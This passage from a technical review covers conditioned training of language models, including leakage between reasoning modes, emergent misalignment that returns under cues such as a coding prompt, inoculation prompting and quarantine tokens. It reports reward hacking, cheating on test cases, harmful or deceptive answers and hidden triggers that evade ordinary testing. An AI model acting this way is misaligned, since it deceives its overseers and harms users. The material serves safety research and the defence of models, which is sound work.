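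Even with a penalty on every measured quality, unmeasured qualities can still change. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained their model on checkable constraints, its score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When a prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models trained this way tend to satisfy the constraint but give a worse recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a preference reward to balance constraint-following with answer quality. CoSAlign caused a smaller drop, averaging 0.9 points across four tests of general ability.

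### Possible reasons for uneven control

Sparse data at some values has the most direct support as an explanation, because scores fell when Pyatkin and colleagues changed only the range of values. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar reason for CoSAlign's most frequent violations, which were in "Other Harms", a category of rare and unrelated risks. That evidence is weaker, since such a vague category may also be hard for a judge to apply. Sparse data at some lengths can't explain L1's errors outside mathematics, because its training covered the range of lengths evenly but lacked other subjects.

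Correlated qualities are a likely cause of side effects. In Guo and colleagues' data, harmlessness ratings are linked to harmful questions, which may explain why the model lost helpfulness on ordinary questions. Nobody has tested this by retraining the model with harmlessness ratings on ordinary questions.

The rewriting experiments provide better evidence. Difficult texts tend to be formal, but the language itself doesn't fully explain the link, because the best of many attempts had much smaller side effects. The model could already write suitable texts but rarely did, and reinforcement learning with an even spread of requests made them more common.

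A third suggestion is that a scorer works in one domain and fails in another. This can't apply to L1, because a program counts tokens equally well in every subject. It is more plausible for learned reward models like those used for MOC, but He and colleagues used reward models for both training and evaluation. If a reward model misjudges humour, the policy can learn the mistake and still score well. Detecting such mistakes would require human ratings or reward models trained on other data.

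Aggarwal and Welleck explain the error on MMLU by saying that long reasoning is of little use there, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Another 500 steps of training cut the average error from 41% to 24%, even though long answers to these questions were no more useful than before. Some of the error must therefore have come from incomplete training.

### A test grid

A developer can find uneven control by asking the model the same questions under every token and recording the results for each combination of conditions separately. For a length token, four subjects, five target values and three wordings make 60 combinations, and asking 50 questions for each requires 3,000 answers. Some subjects, values and wordings should be absent from training, and at least one value should lie outside the trained range. If there is a second token, the test should also cover every pairing of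 the two tokens' values, including pairings that users rarely request.

Each cell should record the average signed miss, the typical size of a miss, and any change in qualities the prompt didn't mention. A separate judge should rate the answer's overall quality. The starting model should be tested on the same grid, because a low score in one cell may only mean that the cell's questions are hard. The grid should also include prompts without any token, to check for leakage.

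The overall average is the least informative result because it can hide large misses on unfamiliar prompts. If 90% of the prompts resemble the training data and miss by 5%, while the rest miss by 60%, the average miss is 10.5%. The worst cells are more useful, but a cell can score low by chance. With 50 questions per cell and a true success rate of 80% everywhere, the lowest of 60 cells would typically score about 67%, so a developer should retest the worst cells with new questions before trying to fix them.

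## Behaviour that appears without its token or stays hidden behind it

Conditioned training doesn't determine how the model treats prompts unlike those in its training data. A prompt may have no token, a reworded token, or a token included by accident, for example in a pasted email that contains the words "Think for 3,000 tokens".

In leakage, behaviour trained under one token appears when that token is absent or different, as when a model reasons at length after being asked to answer at once. In the opposite case, a behaviour seems to be gone in ordinary tests but returns when the prompt contains some cue. Developers usually notice leakage because it shows up in normal use, but they can easily miss hidden behaviour because tests without the cue don't reveal it.

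A model might give a certain kind of answer 98% of the time with a token in the prompt and 2% of the time without it, or about +4 and −4 in log-odds. If the log-odds rise linearly with how closely a prompt resembles the token, a prompt halfway between these cases gets that answer 50% of the time. Another model might give that answer 98% of the time for the exact token and 2% of the time for everything else. If no halfway prompts occur in training, both models have the same training loss.

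### Leakage between reasoning modes

Models with a switch for reasoning provide the most direct evidence of leakage. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports results on the 2024 AIME for Qwen3-8B, an open model with such a switch. With the token for thinking, the model scored 63% and used 11,394 tokens on average. With the token for not thinking, it scored 24% and used 4,062 tokens, which is still a lot for a model that is supposed to answer directly.

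Reinforcement learning can blur the two modes further. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies models trained by reinforcement learning in no-think mode only. Much of their accuracy gain in that mode came from reasoning behaviour that had previously belonged to thinking mode. Interventions on the models' weights, activations and attention heads supported this. A developer who looks only at accuracy could mistake this leakage for a new skill.

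A reward for correct answers encourages models to reason in no-think answers, because reasoning makes answers correct more often. In the AIME figures, full reasoning adds 39 percentage points of accuracy, and a plain correctness reward doesn't penalise it. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes a case reported by Gan and colleagues (2026), in which an answer counted as no-think if it began in the required way. A model could begin that way, reason anyway and collect the higher reward for no-think answers. Some developers cap the length of no-think answers to prevent this. In one system without a cap, no-think answers were nearly as long as those written in thinking mode.

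A length penalty could also remove the incentive. Full reasoning adds about 7,300 tokens in the Qwen example, so a penalty of 0.00006 per token, a fifth of L1's rate, would subtract 0.44 from the reward, more than the 0.39 gain in accuracy adds. Shorter reasoning might still increase the reward if it improved accuracy nearly as much. This kind of leakage seems to come at least partly from an incomplete match score, which developers can correct more easily than unpredictable generalisation.

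### Behaviour that returns under a cue

Research on hidden behaviour has mostly used models trained on bad data. A model fine-tuned on insecure code that nobody asked for can start giving harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Mixing the bad data with ordinary chat appears to prevent this, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the behaviour was really gone.

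They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless chat. Each model then answered eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each. In a second test, a system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. This coding prompt resembles the insecure-code data but contains no request for harm. The table shows the share of misaligned answers:

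| Model and share of insecure code | No system prompt | Coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Adding a small amount of ordinary chat to the training data made the models look safe when the cue was absent, but even a large amount did not make them safe when it was present. Models whose training data was only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers when asked for Python strings. Results also varied between questions, which the averages do not show. On a question about what the model would wish for, misaligned answers became less common at some higher shares of insecure code.

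Training on good data afterwards worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 chat examples. Under the coding prompt, the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, which is about ten times its rate without the prompt but far below the 22.3% above.

Another of their datasets is closer to a control token, because good and bad examples have the same form and a single feature separates them. Recipes with fish contained a poisonous ingredient, while recipes without fish were harmless. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts that began "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" and to none of the prompts about a road trip. The model had learned to separate the two cases, but the cue had broadened from fish dishes to fishing, and the behaviour from poisoned recipes to other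 kinds of harm.

### Requesting bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, developers who can't remove bad examples from their training data deliberately add an instruction that requests the bad behaviour, then omit it when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied this to programming data whose solutions cheated by targeting the test cases. The training prompts included an instruction to hard-code a solution that would pass the tests. After training, the model wrote proper solutions when prompted without that instruction, and it kept what it had learned about programming.

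Wichers and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from an example of a behaviour if it would already behave that way when asked. In supervised training with two possible answers, each example raises the log-odds of its answer in proportion to one minus that answer's probability. If the model cheats 1% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to, the instruction reduces this factor from 0.99 to 0.10 for an example of cheating. Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training tended to inoculate better, although the correlation was noisy. In some cases, inoculation also made the model more willing to comply with harmful prompts.

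The model sees the instruction whenever it learns anything from these examples. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training it on insecure code. Afterwards, even the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers. The same prompt did not do this in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

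A second experiment trained models on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions requested a distinctive format. When asked for that format, models trained without inoculation said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained new models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added to the training prompts. Most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

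Other prompts had the same effect less reliably. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", models from some training runs never claimed to be Hitler, while models from others did so up to 90% of the time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back, although it means the opposite of the inoculation prompt, and so did unrelated prompts that shared a few words with it. A different inoculation prompt, about a well-known twentieth-century person, worked much better, since only prompts very close to it revived the persona. The wording of the inoculation prompt can therefore make a large difference, and there is no reliable way yet to choose it in advance.

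These results make it harder to explain why inoculation works. The model may never have learned the bad behaviour, or may have learned to associate it with the training prompt. In either case, it would behave well when tested without the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues cite an argument that the second process, called conditionalisation, contributes. If so, any fixed text might suppress some behaviour outside the training context, including behaviour the developer wanted to keep. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant changes to the prompt had a much smaller effect than requests for the bad behaviour, so conditionalisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

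Paraphrasing the training prompt many times can help separate inoculation from conditionalisation, because the model can't rely on a particular wording. If a wanted trait then appears without the prompt, its earlier absence was probably due to conditionalisation. The unwanted trait may also come back. A fair test should also compare the models under the prompt used in training, because otherwise the effect of changing the prompt is mixed with the effect of inoculation.

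### A quarantine token

An invented token might avoid accidental cues, because no ordinary prompt contains it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) created one for a quarantine mode in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. A new token has no meaning at first, so they trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. The documents described AI systems that misbehaved in quarantine mode for research purposes and behaved normally elsewhere.

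They then taught the model to chat and fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the quarantine token in the system prompt. In tests without the token, some system prompts mentioned a similar mode in ordinary words. The last row gives the results for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but none of the documents:

| System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Broader misaligned behaviour |
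|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21% | 17% |
| Assistant in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |
| Assistant in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| Assistant in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary assistant, model without the documents | 49% | 41% |

For risky advice, the plain word "quarantine" cancelled the whole benefit. Before the fine-tuning on bad advice, all four prompts had given 0% and 2%, so the words alone weren't responsible. The documents probably linked the new token to ordinary words for the same idea, since they had to explain it. An invented token starts without associations, but it has to gain some for the model to understand it.

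O'Brien and colleagues also varied the documents. In three versions, the quarantine mode was unrelated to misbehaviour: it made the model talk about baking, made it talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect. These versions still reduced risky advice by 9 percentage points and broader misaligned behaviour by 13, compared with 32 and 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. A good part of the protection, especially against broader misaligned behaviour, may therefore come from marking the training context as separate, regardless of what the marker means.

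Expanding the collection of documents from 300 million tokens to 1.8 billion weakened the method's protection. The same method failed in a model with 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than this method on risky advice and about as well on broader behaviour.

Some of the models learned through reinforcement learning instead of imitation, with a judge that rewarded dangerous advice while the token was in the prompt. Without inoculation, this training drove misaligned behaviour close to its maximum, even on unrelated tests. The model trained on the most varied documents kept misaligned behaviour near zero outside quarantine mode in every run, a more consistent result than inoculation prompting produced.

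The boundary weakened when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions. Similar instructions in a test question then brought back some of the misaligned behaviour. English synonyms for the token and prompts that denied the model was in quarantine often did the same, although the effect varied widely between runs. The model kept its improved ability to follow instructions outside quarantine mode.

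### Predicting which prompts are cues

It is hard to explain by meaning alone why an opposite instruction should act as a cue. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for an explanation inside the model. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on bad advice, using an inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

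Kwon and colleagues then tried many other system prompts. For each one, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally, just before it began to answer. They measured how close this state was to the average state for the inoculated training examples. As a comparison, they used a separate model to measure how similar the two prompts were as text. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and how strongly the prompts brought back the suppressed behaviour. The second behaviour was writing in capitals, which the models had learned from foreign-language answers in capitals:

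| Behaviour and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Developers could use this measure to decide which prompts to test first. It is less useful for proving that no dangerous cue remains, because it can only rank prompts that somebody has thought of. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where the correlation was strongest, which gives their measure some advantage over the text comparison. The results are correlations from a single family of models, and they don't establish that the similar hidden state causes the behaviour.

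### Relevance to paired rewards and penalties

The experiments on cues give only indirect evidence about conditioned objectives, because none of them tested an objective that rewards an answer under one token and penalises the same answer under another. Most used supervised training on bad data. O'Brien and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but they rewarded bad advice under the token without penalising it elsewhere.

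When every training example shows bad behaviour, a model can fit the data by behaving badly everywhere. Restricting the behaviour to a cue can even raise the loss slightly. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the cue being present and the same probability to the bad answer, its loss is about 0.05, compared with 0 for a model that always gives the bad answer. Training on preference pairs whose ranking reverses with the token strongly favours behaviour that depends on the token, because a policy that ignores it generally can't fit both rankings.

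A contrast in the training data still doesn't determine how the model treats prompts near the boundary. The fish recipes included both good and bad examples, but the cue still spread to prompts about fishing trips. Pairs that use the same question with different tokens should prevent the model from relying on the subject of the question, as it could with the recipes. However, a reworded token, or an unrelated system prompt that produces a similar hidden state, could still have the same effect as the original token.

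Reinforcement learning also changes the argument for inoculation, so results from supervised inoculation might not carry over to it. If a bad answer earns 1 more reward than a good one, the average push on the bad answer's log-odds is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability. An instruction that raises $p$ from 1% to 90% increases this push from about 0.01 to 0.09, because the model now produces the bad answer often enough to be rewarded for it. But the model also has less to learn, since reaching 99% takes a rise of 2.4 in the log-odds from 90% and 9.2 from 1%.

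Dubiński and colleagues discuss results that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) obtained in Anthropic's own training environments. Inoculation during reinforcement learning reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in tests without the training prompt. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed misaligned behaviour from chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Hidden behaviour can therefore survive reinforcement learning, at least when the safety training covers only some of the relevant situations.

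The most worrying case is a control token meant to elicit harmful answers. Gallego's reversed pairs produced a model that complied with every harmful request in the test under its uncensored prompt. Developers know that such a model has the harmful behaviour, but they don't know which other prompts can trigger it, and Gallego did not test reworded versions. The evidence from bad data seems relevant enough to justify such tests before anyone uses a token of this kind. With a length or tone token, it is usually harmless and often useful if similar prompts have a similar effect.

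### Defaults, near misses and the model's own answers

Training on prompts without a token can give the model a good default, but it doesn't prevent a cue from triggering bad behaviour. The chat examples in Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures taught the models such a default, but the coding prompt still brought out misaligned answers.

Developers could train the model to give ordinary answers to prompts that resemble a token but shouldn't trigger its behaviour. In the example with log-odds of +4 and −4, they would train it to stay at 2% for the halfway prompt. The uncertain region would then shrink to the gap between that prompt and the real token. Hidden-state similarity could help them find prompts to include. O'Brien and colleagues tested near misses but didn't train on them, so their results don't show how well this would work.

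*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a related method for inoculated models. Developers collect the model's answers without the inoculation prompt, then train it to give the same answers with the prompt. This is meant to stop the prompt from acting as a trigger, which makes sense if nobody needs it after training. A control token has to keep working, so developers could apply the method only to inputs similar to it.

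Training against near misses can also teach the model to ignore legitimate requests in new wordings, such as a request for a "relaxed" style when the training prompts said "casual". The method therefore suits tokens that unlock risky behaviour better than tokens for style or length, where a strict boundary would do more harm than good.

The source of the training answers also affects how much misalignment the prompt brings back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that requested them. When the prompt was restored, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if the answers came from Qwen3-32B. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers also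 helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but it did not help Qwen3-32B.

Adding reasoning to the training data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 too. Under the inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time in the original setup, 6.3% when the training answers came from a reasoning model with the reasoning removed, and 3.1% when the reasoning was included. The reasoning may explain that the user wanted a wrong answer, which gives the model a harmless interpretation of the example. Reinforcement learning already uses the model's own answers, and often its reasoning, so it may provide some of this protection.

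### A separate control channel

The approaches above all put the token in the same stream of text as everything else. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) instead changes the network for models with a thinking switch, giving each layer one set of feed-forward parameters for thinking and another for answering directly. The token determines which set is active for the whole sequence. The paper reports shorter answers, much less leakage and better accuracy in no-think mode than training alone achieved. This design suits a switch with two positions, but a separate set of parameters for every possible written rule would be impractical.

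The MANCELLE models from Castillo and colleagues have a more general channel, which they learn to use from the start of pretraining. An encoder reads a list of features that the coming text should or shouldn't have, chosen from 844 in the larger model. A decoder writes the text and can read the encoder's output, but nothing the decoder reads or writes can change that output. In an ordinary model, a few Reddit-style sentences can shift the following text towards that style. If the source is a separate input, the model doesn't have to infer it from those sentences.

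Castillo and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter version of MANCELLE with an automated search for added text that would remove a requested concept from the answer. MANCELLE kept 92% of its concept score with a control signal from examples and 88% with one from a written description. Pythia, fine-tuned on the same steered conversations, kept 85% with an instruction and 73% with a list of features. Two stronger general models that received the request only in their prompts kept 26% and 19%. Against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, MANCELLE lost 2 of 37 concepts with signals from examples and 1 of 33 with signals from descriptions.

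These tests show that ordinary text can't easily cancel a request in the separate channel, but they don't show whether text can bring out behaviour that nobody requested through the channel. This matters most when no signal is set, because the model then predicts the features of the next passage from the text so far and uses its prediction as the signal. The text can therefore still influence the default. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, though they expect it to require access to the model's internals. Attacks that wrote directly into those internals weakened MANCELLE's control about as much as they weakened other methods.

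Adding a separate channel also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to learn it during pretraining. Castillo and colleagues reused a small labelled dataset for many passes, and estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. MANCELLE scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia model, and they attribute the lower score to the repeated data. The separate channel still gave stronger control under attack in a more closely matched comparison at about 400 million parameters, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on differences between MANCELLE and Pythia.

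### Who may set the token

Providers can also restrict access to the token. In the review scheme proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the provider can change a customer's rule before approving it, and ordinary users can't replace it. Training the model to prioritise system prompts over users' messages would help protect the rule from users who try to override it in their questions.

This reduces deliberate misuse, but it relies on the reviewer recognising a dangerous prompt. Few reviewers would object to "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which drew misaligned answers from Dubiński and colleagues' inoculated model. So a provider needs to test each approved prompt on the trained model as well as read it.
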